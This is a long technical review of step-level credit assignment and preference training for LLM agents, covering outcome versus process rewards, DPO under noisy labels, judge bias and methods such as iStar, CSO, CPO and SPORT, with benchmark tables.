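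Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that collect their own data as they learn. With good coverage, outcomes are again almost as informative as step rewards. But the paper also constructs two-step tasks whose rewards depend on $d$ features. The number of attempts needed to learn these tasks grows roughly with $d^2$ with step rewards, but exponentially in $d$ with outcomes alone. These tasks are artificial, but they show that outcomes alone can be insufficient even when a task is short.

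Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reports that step labels can reduce the number of solutions needed to learn a verifier, a model that decides whether a finished chain of reasoning reached the right answer. For chains of $n$ steps, learning from outcome labels takes about $n/\ln n$ times as many solutions as learning from step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The gap exists only if different models can give the same answers equally often while reasoning differently. Guo notes that this result is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which concerns learning a policy and ignores polynomial factors, so it leaves room for a gap of this size.

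The proof is less convincing than the statement. Guo compares an upper bound on the error when training with step labels to a lower bound on the error when training with outcome labels. With $T$ training solutions, both bounds shrink at roughly the rate $n \ln T / T$, so comparing them doesn't produce a ratio of $n/\ln n$. The experimental support is better. On MATH, reducing the verifier's error to 15% took 4.8 times as many solutions with outcome labels as with step labels. The formula predicts 5.4 times as many, or 4.1 after allowing for mistakes in the step labels.

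Even if the formula is right, it counts solutions rather than labels. A 20-step solution needs 20 step labels, so using 6.7 times fewer solutions still means producing about three times as many labels. When a program can label outcomes automatically, the extra labeling isn't worthwhile unless generating solutions takes a lot of time or compute.

### Step credit without step labels

If outcomes contain most of the information, a trainer can try to extract it without labelling any steps. IPR does this with extra rollouts from each step, but other methods get step scores from the agent's earlier attempts or from existing models.

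Jia and colleagues prove that a trainer loses nothing by rewarding each step with its advantage, measured under any policy, whereas raw success rates can mislead. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success and takes a step that changes nothing. Its chance of success is still 80%, but the step's advantage is zero. An agent rewarded with the success rate at every step can therefore gain by staying in positions where success is likely. Step-level preference pairs avoid this problem because both steps follow the same history, so the success rate before the step cancels when they are compared.

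#### Comparing steps from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which groups actions that different attempts took from the same state. Suppose the agent tries the same shopping request eight times and reaches the same product page in five attempts. In three of them it chooses "black and blue" and scores 0.92 on average, and in the other two it chooses "plain black" and averages 0.75. GiGPO uses this difference to credit the better choice without any new rollouts.

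The method relies on states repeating exactly. That happens often in a simulated shop but rarely in a conversation, where two attempts can diverge after the first sentence.

#### iStar

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, avoid the need for repeated states with a method called iStar. During reinforcement learning, the agent makes several attempts at each task, and a program or a judge sorts them into better and worse. A second language model $\pi_\phi$ then learns from pairs of whole attempts, using the DPO loss with the agent's previous version $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as the reference. The score for a single step is

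$$r_\phi(h_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid x, h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid x, h_t)}.$$

A step scores above zero if learning from the pairs has made it more likely. The DPO loss compares the sums of these scores over whole attempts, so training $\pi_\phi$ means dividing the credit for each success among its steps. A single pair gives little information about how to divide it. Over many pairs, though, steps that appear mainly in successful attempts become more likely, much as the regression of Jia and colleagues would assign them higher rewards.

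The agent learns from both kinds of credit. For step $t$ of attempt $i$, the training signal is

$$A(a_t^i) = A^E(\tau_i) + \alpha\, A^S(a_t^i),$$

where $A^E$ compares the attempt's outcome with those of the other attempts at the same task, and $A^S$ compares the step's score with those of all the steps in them. The constant $\alpha$, set to 1 in the main experiments, balances the two.

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and a bad push can be impossible to undo. RLOO, in the table below, is the reinforcement-learning method to which they added the step scores, and by itself it uses only outcomes. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs, with the spread between runs:

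| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

Outcome rewards alone account for most of the improvement over the untrained model. Step credit adds a useful further gain, although iStar's lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the variation between runs. iStar also matched plain RLOO's final score there in about half as many training steps.

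Another experiment, with a single training run, replaced the inferred scores in VisualSokoban with the game's own step rewards. The success rate was 87.5%, compared with 85.9% for outcomes alone and 93.0% for iStar. Step rewards from the environment aren't necessarily better for training than credit inferred from results, since a game's designers may have chosen them for other purposes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also used SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social conversations in which each speaker has private goals. No program can check the result, so a language model scores how far the agent achieved its goals, from 0 to 10. On the harder conversations, a Llama model's score rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when talking to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when talking to GPT-4o. These are gains of about 2% and 7%. They are reported as gains of up to 14% and 48%, but those figures are the differences in points,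 0.14 and 0.48, multiplied by 100. The method can run without a program to check outcomes, but any mistakes the judge makes about whole conversations carry over into the step scores.

#### Progress advantage

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, obtain step scores without training a scorer at all. They compare a model that has already been through reinforcement learning with the version from before. The derivation follows that of DPO. For the best policy $\pi^*$ under a penalty for drifting from its reference, it gives

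$$Q^*(h,a) - V^*(h) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)},$$

where $Q^*(h,a)$ is the expected result of taking action $a$ at history $h$ and continuing with the best policy, and $V^*(h)$ is the value of being at $h$, both counting the penalty. The left-hand side is the advantage of the action, which Oh and colleagues call *progress advantage*. The formula holds even when the environment is unpredictable, because $Q^*$ already averages over everything it might return. The same ratio would not recover the exact reward in that case, for the reason that masked DPO needs a correction for luck.

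They used the scores to judge attempts, not to train an agent. In one test, a model made eight attempts at each task, and they used the scores to pick one. Compared with picking at random, this raised the average success rate across four sets of agent tasks from 33.1% to 38.8% for Gemma4-4B and from 54.7% to 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. Always picking a successful attempt when there was one would have given 45.4% and 67.5%.

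The gains came mainly from WebShop and an airline customer-service benchmark. On the other two sets, the selected attempts did no better than a single attempt in which the model always chose its most likely next word. Oh and colleagues chose how to combine word-level scores separately for each application. This favours their method, although they report that one fixed choice still beat the alternatives.

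Another test measured how well progress advantage predicted whether an attempt at a customer-service task would succeed. On retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, predicted success much better than progress advantage did for three of the four agents. On airline tasks, progress advantage was better for three of the four.

The formula assumes that training has reached the best possible policy and that the true reference model is available. Developers rarely publish the intermediate versions of their models, so an outsider usually has to substitute another model. Oh and colleagues measured the effect of this substitution on Sokoban with a small model they had trained themselves. With the true reference, selecting by score yielded a successful attempt for all 64 test puzzles, from 128 attempts at each. With a substitute, it beat random selection by only 4.1 points.

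The method also still needs good outcome signals, because it recovers preferences that reinforcement learning has already put into the model. If the original rewards were wrong, the step scores will be wrong too.

### Tested where they are needed least

Oh and colleagues point out that process reward models are hardest to build for the agents that most need step-by-step evaluation, because these agents' attempts are long and often can't be rerun from the middle. But the experiments come mostly from mathematics, shopping tasks and puzzles, where a trainer could make a lot of progress using outcomes alone.

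In mathematics, the alternative to step labels is an automatic answer check that takes almost no effort. Without such a check, someone has to read the whole solution to decide whether it is right, and Lightman and colleagues observe that this amounts to finding its first mistake. A reader who has found the first mistake has already produced the step labels up to that point. So the argument that step labels take more work loses much of its force on tasks that a program can't check, at least when a failure has an identifiable first mistake, which a weak negotiation may not have.

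However, the good results for step credit may not carry over to tasks where a judge, rather than a program, scores the outcome. GiGPO and iStar infer step credit from outcomes, which were accurate on WebShop and Sokoban. If a judge scores an attempt wrongly, both methods can spread the error across every step of that attempt. Labelling steps directly avoids this dependence on outcomes, but the results then depend on how often the labels are right.

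Outcome checks can still help answer this question if trainers use them only to score the finished model. Lightman and colleagues did something similar when they trained small reward models on step labels from another model and tested the reward models against stored answers. But the labelling model had been trained on hundreds of thousands of human labels for mathematics problems, and few other kinds of work have comparable data.

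## What is lost when there is no ground truth?

Suppose a company that makes cargo bikes asks an agent for a report on whether to sell them in Poland. The agent searches for sales figures, reads trade articles, estimates the size of the market and writes the report. A trainer who wants to build step-level pairs from this work has no stored answer to compare it with. Without one, it is hard to tell which attempts failed, which of their steps were mistakes, whether a different step would have led to a better report, and whether the agent has improved after training.

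### Which reports failed?

Step-DPO starts from failed solutions, which a program finds by comparing their answers with the correct ones. With market reports, somebody has to read the attempts, and readers disagree. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts picked the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the experts got only about 43% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This chance-corrected figure was about 50% for law and regulation and 35% for the arts.

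If one report in each pair were truly better and the experts made independent mistakes, this level of agreement would mean a single expert picks the better report about 83% of the time. But some of the disagreement probably comes from different preferences rather than mistakes. One reader may want a firm recommendation and another a full account of the uncertainties, in which case there may be no fact about which report is better.

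A language model can read more reports than an expert can, but it may not separate good ones from bad. *QUEST* (2026) describes research agents trained with a judge that compares each response with a reference report. When the researchers removed the reference, about half of the responses scored close to 1, the top of the scale. Two responses that both score near the top can't form a useful preference pair. With the reference in place, the researchers had a different model rank three responses to each of 45 tasks. It disagreed with the original judge on 22 of the 135 pairwise comparisons, mostly between responses with close scores. A good reference therefore helps a lot, but a company commissioning a report on Polish cargo bikes presumably doesn't already have one.

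### What counts as a mistake?

Even when everyone agrees that a report is bad, it can be unclear whether a particular step was a mistake. Suppose the agent found two estimates of annual sales, 9,000 from a trade association and 15,000 from a consultancy that also counts delivery tricycles, and used the higher one. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the company plans to sell, and the choice may have done no harm if the agent explained the difference two pages later. The paper on SDPO, a method for training agents for social conversations, also notes that errors in such conversations are ambiguous.

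Agents that answer factual questions also take many steps that are neither true nor false, such as typing a search query. But a stored answer lets researchers define a mistake by its effect on the result. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, call a step critical if replacing it turns a failed attempt into a successful one. They read a sample of the steps their judge had flagged as possibly critical and found that about 26% were problems with tools, including poorly worded searches, 25% were reasoning errors, 13% were misunderstandings of the task, and 12% were failures to extract information the agent had already found. The rest were a mixture.

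Without a stored answer, a trainer can't apply this definition. What remains is an opinion about what a good analyst would have done.

### Does the preferred step lead to a better result?

A judge may rate looking up import statistics as a better step for the agent than reading another consultancy's summary. The trainer could test this with rollouts from each step, but only if they could tell which of the finished reports were better. It is simpler to accept the judge's choice, as Li, Gao and colleagues do when they train their multimodal agents.

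Li, Zeng and colleagues come closest to measuring what this costs. Their method, Critical Step Optimization (CSO), uses both a judge and a check of the outcome:

1. The agent attempts the training tasks, and the researchers keep the attempts that failed.
2. At each step of a failed attempt, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions.
3. Claude also acts as the judge, using a rubric to score the agent's action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the agent's action scores low (the threshold is 0.45) and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
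4. The agent continues from each high-scoring alternative to the end of the task.
5. If its final answer is correct, the alternative and the original action form a step-level pair.

The agent was CK-Pro-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned for research tasks. The main test was GAIA-Text-103, a set of 103 questions at three levels of difficulty that require searching and several steps of reasoning. A language model compared each answer with the stored one. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs:

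| Training | All | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 35.9 | 46.2 | 34.6 | 8.3 |
| ETO | 38.9 | 51.2 | 36.5 | 8.3 |
| Step-DPO on every step, using the judge's scores | 38.9 | 53.3 | 34.6 | 8.3 |
| IPR | 44.6 | 56.4 | 42.3 | 16.7 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 61.5 | 48.1 | 16.7 |

On XBench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 search tasks, CSO raised the score from 23 to 29, while Step-DPO reached 25 and IPR 24.

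Li, Zeng and colleagues then removed the judge's selection and the outcome check in turn:

| How they chose the pairs | Number of pairs | GAIA-Text-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and outcome check | 671 | 49.5 |
| Outcome check only | 1,967 | 48.5 |
| Judge only | 4,126 | 43.6 |

The judge alone produced 7.7 of the full method's 13.6-point gain, using six times as many pairs. The 5.9-point gap is about six questions out of 103, so part of it could be luck. But the judge-only version also seems to have used ground truth, because it started from attempts that the stored answers had marked as failures. A trainer with no answers would also have to guess which attempts to correct.

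If the 671 pairs are a subset of the 4,126, as the design suggests, only about one in six of the judge's proposals passed the check. The others weren't necessarily bad, because a small agent can take a good step and still fail later. A pair that passed doesn't prove the new step is better either, because the evidence is one success against one failure. If the agent would succeed 30% of the time from that point whichever step it took, an alternative that was no better would still pass the check 30% of the time. Filtering by the judge may remove some of these lucky passes, which would explain how the full method did at least as well as the outcome check alone with a third of the pairs.

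The results by difficulty are more worrying for open-ended work. Step-DPO used the same judge as CSO, but trained on every step without checking outcomes. It gained 7.1 points on the easiest questions (Level 1) and nothing on Levels 2 and 3. Li, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the judge becomes less accurate as the reasoning gets harder. This is plausible, since the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered 77% of the Level 1 questions correctly when it attempted them itself, but only 58% at Level 2 and 33% at Level 3. The lack of a gain at Level 3 means little because that level has just 12 questions, but Level 2 has 52.

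An outcome check doesn't fully make up for a weaker judge either. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, CSO scored 53.3% on Level 1 instead of 61.5%, a difference of about three questions.

CSO worked best when the preferred steps came from Claude and the dispreferred ones from the agent. The score was 42.7% when both came from the agent and 46.6% when both came from Claude. Lai and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where the model learned more from its own correct steps than from GPT-4's. The outcome check may explain the difference, because it keeps only the Claude steps that the agent followed up successfully.

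Checking the outcomes added little computation. Not counting the agent's own attempts, CSO used about 168 million tokens to build the pairs for one round of training, compared with 141 million for Step-DPO. The trainer of the market-report agent could probably use that much extra computation too, but has no answer to check the outcomes against.

### What wrong labels do to DPO

When a judge's opinion is the only evidence, some pairs will have the wrong step marked as preferred. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse the simplest case, in which a random share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs have their labels swapped. Let $a_w$ be the step that really is better, and let $m$ be the margin, the quantity to which the DPO loss applies the logistic function:

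$$m = \beta\,[\,g_\theta(a_w \mid x, h) - g_\theta(a_l \mid x, h)\,]$$

Averaged over correct and swapped labels, the loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

If no labels are wrong, this keeps falling as $m$ grows, so training always favours a larger margin. If some are wrong, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon$, which gives

$$m^* = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

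With 20% of the labels swapped, the best-fitting margin is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. Above that value, the swapped pairs pull the margin down more strongly than the correct pairs push it up.

At $\beta = 0.4$, a margin of 1.39 means that training has made the better step 32 times as likely relative to the worse one. If the agent originally favoured the worse step by 100 to 1, it will still choose it about three times out of four. The cap falls quickly as the labels get worse:

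| Labels swapped | Best-fitting margin | Largest change in the odds at $\beta = 0.4$ | Pairs needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 1,574-fold | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 2.20 | 243-fold | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.39 | 32-fold | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.85 | 8-fold | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.41 | 3-fold | 25 times |

The last column follows from a theorem by Chowdhury and colleagues about a corrected version of DPO that is given the share $\varepsilon$ of swapped labels. The theorem's upper bound on the error is proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs.

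The cap applies to the average over many similar pairs, but a large model can memorise individual pairs, including mislabelled ones, and its margins can then go past the cap in either direction. In experiments with language models, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the quality of ordinary DPO fell steadily as the share of swapped labels rose.

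Random label errors can be partly corrected. Luo and colleagues train a model with ordinary DPO, then reduce the weight of pairs whose labels conflict with the model's ranking, and reverse the labels that conflict most strongly. The win rate of a model trained with this correction didn't fall as the share of swapped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it was higher than that of a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. But they also prove that one label per pair isn't enough to reliably identify which close comparisons are mislabeled. Even someone who knew the true margin $d$, and thought a swap had a 50% chance, would misjudge whether the label was swapped with a probability of at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% for a margin of 1.

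Errors also accumulate over a long task. If a market report depends on five choices and a judge has an independent 80% chance of being right about each, it gets all five right only 33% of the time. An agent trained on the judge's labels can do better than the judge, because DPO trains it on many pairs about similar choices, most of them labeled correctly.

This advantage disappears if the judge makes the same mistake every time. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs offer a choice between a precise sales figure from one source and a range based on several, and the range is better in all 200. A judge that always prefers the precise figure but is right about everything else labels 80% of the pairs correctly, the same accuracy as a judge that makes random errors on 20% of them. But every label for that kind of choice is wrong. No correct labels limit the margin, so training can keep pushing it in the wrong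 direction.

Collecting more labels from this judge makes the agent more confident in the mistake. The correction by Luo and colleagues wouldn't help much either, because a model that has learned the bias will agree with the biased labels. A different training method may give some protection. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trained policies to match a separate reward model, and this worked about as well as DPO on unbiased preferences and significantly better on biased ones. Over repeated rounds of training, an agent can also discover biases that the original pairs didn't show.

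### When judges beat checked answers

A judge's step labels can be at least as good as those from outcome checks. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the two on the same 860,000 solutions. For the outcome-check (Monte Carlo) labels, they ran eight completions from each step and marked the step correct if any reached the stored answer. For the judge's labels, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct assess each step. They trained a process reward model on each set of labels, and others on a public Monte Carlo data set and on Lightman and colleagues' human labels.

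The test was ProcessBench, which asks a model to find the first error in a solution or to report that there isn't one. The score combines the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the error with the share of sound solutions that it accepts, and is low if either share is low:

| Source of the step labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
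| Monte Carlo, public data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Monte Carlo labels gave the best results on GSM8K's school problems, but the judge's labels gave scores about twice as high on the two sets of olympiad-level problems. The human labels produced the highest average despite covering the fewest solutions. But those solutions were different from the others, so only the comparison between the judge's labels and the new Monte Carlo data isolates the effect of the labels.

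The order reversed when Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used the same reward models to pick one of eight solutions and then checked its final answer. Monte Carlo labels averaged 65.9%, the judge's 65.3% and human labels 64.9%. These differences are small, and a majority vote beat all three with 66.2%. The order may have reversed partly because some solutions reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and a reward model that detects the faulty reasoning may reject them, which lowers its score.

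A Monte Carlo label can be wrong because of the model that completes the solution. A faulty step gets a good label if a strong model corrects it later, and a correct step gets a bad label if a weak model fails after it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this policy-dependent noise. With seven models producing the completions, the labels matched human judgements only 61% to 67% of the time, and larger models didn't consistently produce better labels.

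One example asks for the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution reaches 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100. In another problem, the same model scored a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 to 23 at only 40.3.

To reduce the noise, Xie, Xu and colleagues had a language model read the completions. If a completion reached the right answer only by correcting the step in question, they stopped counting it as evidence that the step was correct. This raised the reward model's average ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. They then retrained the reward model several times, each time replacing the labels that strongly conflicted with its predictions, which brought the score to 57.4. They tested the reward models only on finding errors and ranking solutions, so it is unknown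 how much the cleaner labels would improve a policy trained on them.

Outcome-based labels can also improve without a judge. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the strength of the model that completes the solutions by dividing its success rate after a step by its success rate on the whole problem. If a model solves a problem half the time and succeeds in 40% of its completions from a given step, the step gets 0.8 instead of 0.4. *SCAN* applies the correction to the steps around and before the first apparent error, and trains mainly on problems that the model usually solves. These changes raised the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1, and the paper's larger data set gave better results than the human labels. The judge's lead over Monte Carlo labels therefore depends on how carefully the trainer processes the rollouts.

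A judge and an outcome check can also be combined, as in CSO. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, yet a reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

The comparison is encouraging for the cargo-bike report in one way, because even a perfect record of what happened in the Polish market wouldn't show which of the agent's steps were bad, so the steps would have to be judged individually anyway. But the judge in these experiments assessed mathematics, where a step has a definite meaning and models have had a lot of training on problems with known answers. The researchers could also measure the judge's accuracy because people had already marked the errors in ProcessBench. There is no comparable set of market reports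 with the mistakes marked in a way most analysts would accept.

### Testing the agent with a related judge

Trainers can also use stored answers to check whether training has worked. When Li, Zeng and colleagues trained an agent with ETO for several rounds, its score on the Level 1 questions rose at first but was below its starting level by the third round. The market-report agent has no stored answers, so its trainer would probably have to rely on a judge instead.

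If this judge also chose the preferred steps, the evaluation is circular. An agent that has learned to quote one precise figure will score higher with a judge that rewards precise figures, even if its reports are no more useful. In the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) call this problem "evaluator entanglement". They apply the term to related judges as well as identical ones, because models from the same family may share preferences.

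Using a larger model for the final test doesn't necessarily avoid this. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares ways of using judges to train models on medical and scientific questions. One of the two training judges is GPT-OSS-20B. The final grader, described as external, is GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much such relationships can distort results. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each write answers to 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set. Both large models then judged the two small ones. On average, a judge gave its own student a win rate 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' win rates for that student. If that mean were 50%, the student's own teacher would give it about 62% and the other judge about 38%.

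The bias was almost as strong when the answers came from a model that had learned from the judge. It fell to 8.9% when teacher and judge were different models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they were from different series by the same developer. It was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The bias was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on subjective ones, including writing.

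The judges rarely did better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it might be biased is unlikely to help. A small classifier could tell the students apart 82% of the time, apparently from features such as style and format. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the bias between GPT-4o and Gemini.

Training with DPO on a judge's preferences produced a smaller bias (5.2%) than fine-tuning on the judge's answers (23.6%). This is encouraging for step-wise preference learning, but the experiment used a fixed set of pairs of whole answers. An agent that trains on new preferences from the same judge in every round has more opportunities to learn what that judge favors.

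Some improvements hold up when the judge changes. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), researchers improved an agent's instructions using scores from one family of models, then rescored 12 new tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, which belongs to another. The gain was 0.129 according to Claude and 0.069 according to the original judges. The original judges were more lenient where the two families disagreed on individual decisions, but leniency doesn't inflate a gain if it raises the scores before and after by the same amount. However, the check was small, and a judge from another family can still make the same mistakes. If both judges rely on the same wrong sales figure, their agreement isn't evidence that the report is right.

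Yang, Fu and colleagues recommend using a fixed panel of judges and measuring how well it agrees with people on a separate sample. For market reports, this would take a lot of reading. Suppose the trained agent writes the better report 60% of the time. With readers who always picked the better report, it would take about 100 comparisons to put the agent's win rate two standard errors above an even split. With readers who picked the better report 83% of the time, the agent would appear to win only about 56.5% of comparisons, and it would take about 235 of them. An expert would have to read two reports for each comparison.

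## What has been tried without ground truth, and how well did it work?

Trainers who can't check answers mostly use a language model to judge the agent's work. Some use the model they are training and others use a stronger one, and it may judge a single step or a whole attempt. Many of these experiments use questions with stored answers, which the researchers use only for the final test, not for training. These tasks are less open-ended than the cargo-bike report, but having answers to test against makes the results easier to trust.

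### Self-evaluation

*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) takes step-level preference pairs from a tree search that the model scores itself. At each step, the model proposes ten candidates. For each one, it writes a short justification, then rates the candidate as "likely" to help answer the question (10 points) or "impossible" (1 point). The researchers repeat the assessment and average the points to reduce randomness. The search keeps the five best candidates at each step and continues until the model states an answer.

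Steps on the paths that the search selects become the preferred ones, and the other candidates from the same history become the dispreferred ones. Training uses the ordinary step-level loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$. About 200 questions produce roughly 6,500 pairs, and no part of the process uses a stored answer.

Zhang, Du and colleagues tested the method, called CPO, on seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, fact-checking and school arithmetic. Stored answers determined the scores, so the final test was independent of the model's opinion of itself. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

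| Model | Fine-tuning on the selected paths | CPO | Untrained model with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 38.3 | 40.9 | 39.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 43.1 | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.8 | 49.1 | 47.8 |

CPO raised average accuracy by up to 4.3 points over the untrained models. The trained models answered directly and did about as well as tree search, which took more than 50 times as long. The method can work if a model is better at recognising a good step than at producing one on the first attempt.

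One of the questions is when the author of the poem "Annabel Lee" enlisted in the army. Without training, the model finds Edgar Allan Poe's enlistment date, then looks up the date of his death and gives that as its answer. After training, it still looks up his death unnecessarily, but it does so first, then finds his enlistment date and answers correctly.

Training on pairs of whole paths from the same search worked worse than fine-tuning on the selected paths. Zhang, Du and colleagues attribute this to the openings that paired paths share, which made up 28% of the text in one data set. Shared openings cancel out in a loss that compares whole paths, so good early steps get no credit. Using a separate pair at every step makes each step on a selected path the preferred option once.

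Zhang, Du and colleagues did use ground truth to choose their tasks before training, however. They picked kinds of task on which tree search had already improved the models' accuracy, which they could only know from stored answers. Someone training a model on open-ended tasks couldn't tell in advance whether its self-evaluation was good enough to learn from.

Repeating the method didn't steadily improve results either. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each combine two facts, LLaMA2-7B's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 33.6% after two rounds, then fell to 31.2% after a third. That drop is only three questions, but Zhang, Du and colleagues suspect that training makes the model's candidates less varied, which would leave later searches with fewer good alternatives to find.

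### Judging steps instead of answers

Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, tested whether to select training data by judging the steps or by checking the answers. They had Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, attempt 10,000 HotPotQA questions five times each with a search tool. They then compared four ways of choosing from the 50,000 attempts:

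- no filter
- a process filter, which kept an attempt if Gemini 1.5 Pro considered every step reasonable given what came before
- an outcome filter, which kept an attempt if its final answer matched the stored one
- both filters together

The training method SWiRL splits an attempt with five actions into five histories, and the model writes its own next action for each. Gemini 1.5 Pro scores these actions, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely, without using preference pairs.

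When each version used the same number of attempts, the process filter alone gave the best results. The outcome filter usually gave worse results than no filter, but not on MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step questions. Goldie and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from seeing failed attempts as well as successful ones. Another possible explanation is that the outcome filter removes the hardest questions, because the model seldom answers them correctly, and leaves it practising what it can already do.

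Outcome labels could still be useful under either explanation. The stored answers were used only to choose which situations the model practised on, and the rewards always came from Gemini. The experiment therefore compares ways of choosing practice situations, and a fair test of outcome rewards would need to reward correct answers. The filters had a different effect on ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy recorded actions. It worked better on attempts that had passed both filters than on those that had passed only the process filter, presumably because copying failed attempts trains the model to fail.

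For the main comparison, GPT-4o graded 300 answers from each test set. This grader had no role in the training:

| Test set | Before training | After training on process-filtered attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| CofCA, questions about an altered version of Wikipedia | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| MuSiQue | 35.4% | 43.6% |

The improvement also carried over to arithmetic, where training on HotPotQA raised accuracy on GSM8K from 65% to 76%. Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the rewards and graded the GSM8K answers, but numerical answers leave little room for biased grading. The trained model even beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on CofCA and one other dataset, so it had learned to do more than imitate the model that judged it.

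Goldie and colleagues also report that the share of reasonable steps on HotPotQA rose from 82.5% to 91.0%. This is weaker evidence, because they measured it with the same model and prompt they had used to filter the training data.

### Judging a step after it has run

Li, Gao and colleagues wait until a step has run before they ask a judge about it. Their agent answers questions about images and documents by writing short pieces of Python that call tools, such as a web search or a program that locates objects in a picture. The training tasks are synthetic. Their method, SPORT, handles each step as follows:

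1. The agent samples five candidate actions, each consisting of a thought and some code.
2. The environment runs all five.
3. A verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the task, the history, the five actions and their results, and picks the best action.
4. The chosen action forms a step-level pair with each of the other four.
5. The agent continues from the chosen action and repeats the process until it considers the task finished.

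In SPORT, a task with four steps yields 16 preference pairs. The method uses no rollouts and does not check the final answer. SPORT collected about 16,000 pairs, in rounds of 500 tasks, and trained the agent on them with DPO.

The final tests were GTA, a set of 229 practical tasks involving images, and GAIA. Both have reference answers, so the verifier's opinion didn't affect the scores:

| Measure | Before SPORT | After SPORT |
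|---|---|---|
| GTA, correct answers | 53.85% | 60.26% |
| GTA, correct use of tools | 64.63% | 72.41% |
| GTA, code that runs without errors | 84.32% | 91.87% |
| GAIA, correct answers | 16.97% | 20.61% |
| GAIA, Level 1 | 26.42% | 35.85% |
| GAIA, Level 2 | 15.12% | 16.28% |
| GAIA, Level 3 | 3.84% | 3.84% |

These percentages are out of 156 graded answers on GTA and 165 on GAIA, so the trained agent got ten more right on GTA and six more on GAIA. The GTA score varied by about 1.5 points over five runs, but repeated runs on the same questions can't show how the agent would do on different ones.

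Five of the six extra GAIA answers were at Level 1, the easiest. Li, Zeng and colleagues trained a search agent on a judge's scores, without checking outcomes at each branch, and it improved only at Level 1. Both results fit the idea that a judge helps mainly with steps that are easy to assess, although the numbers are small.

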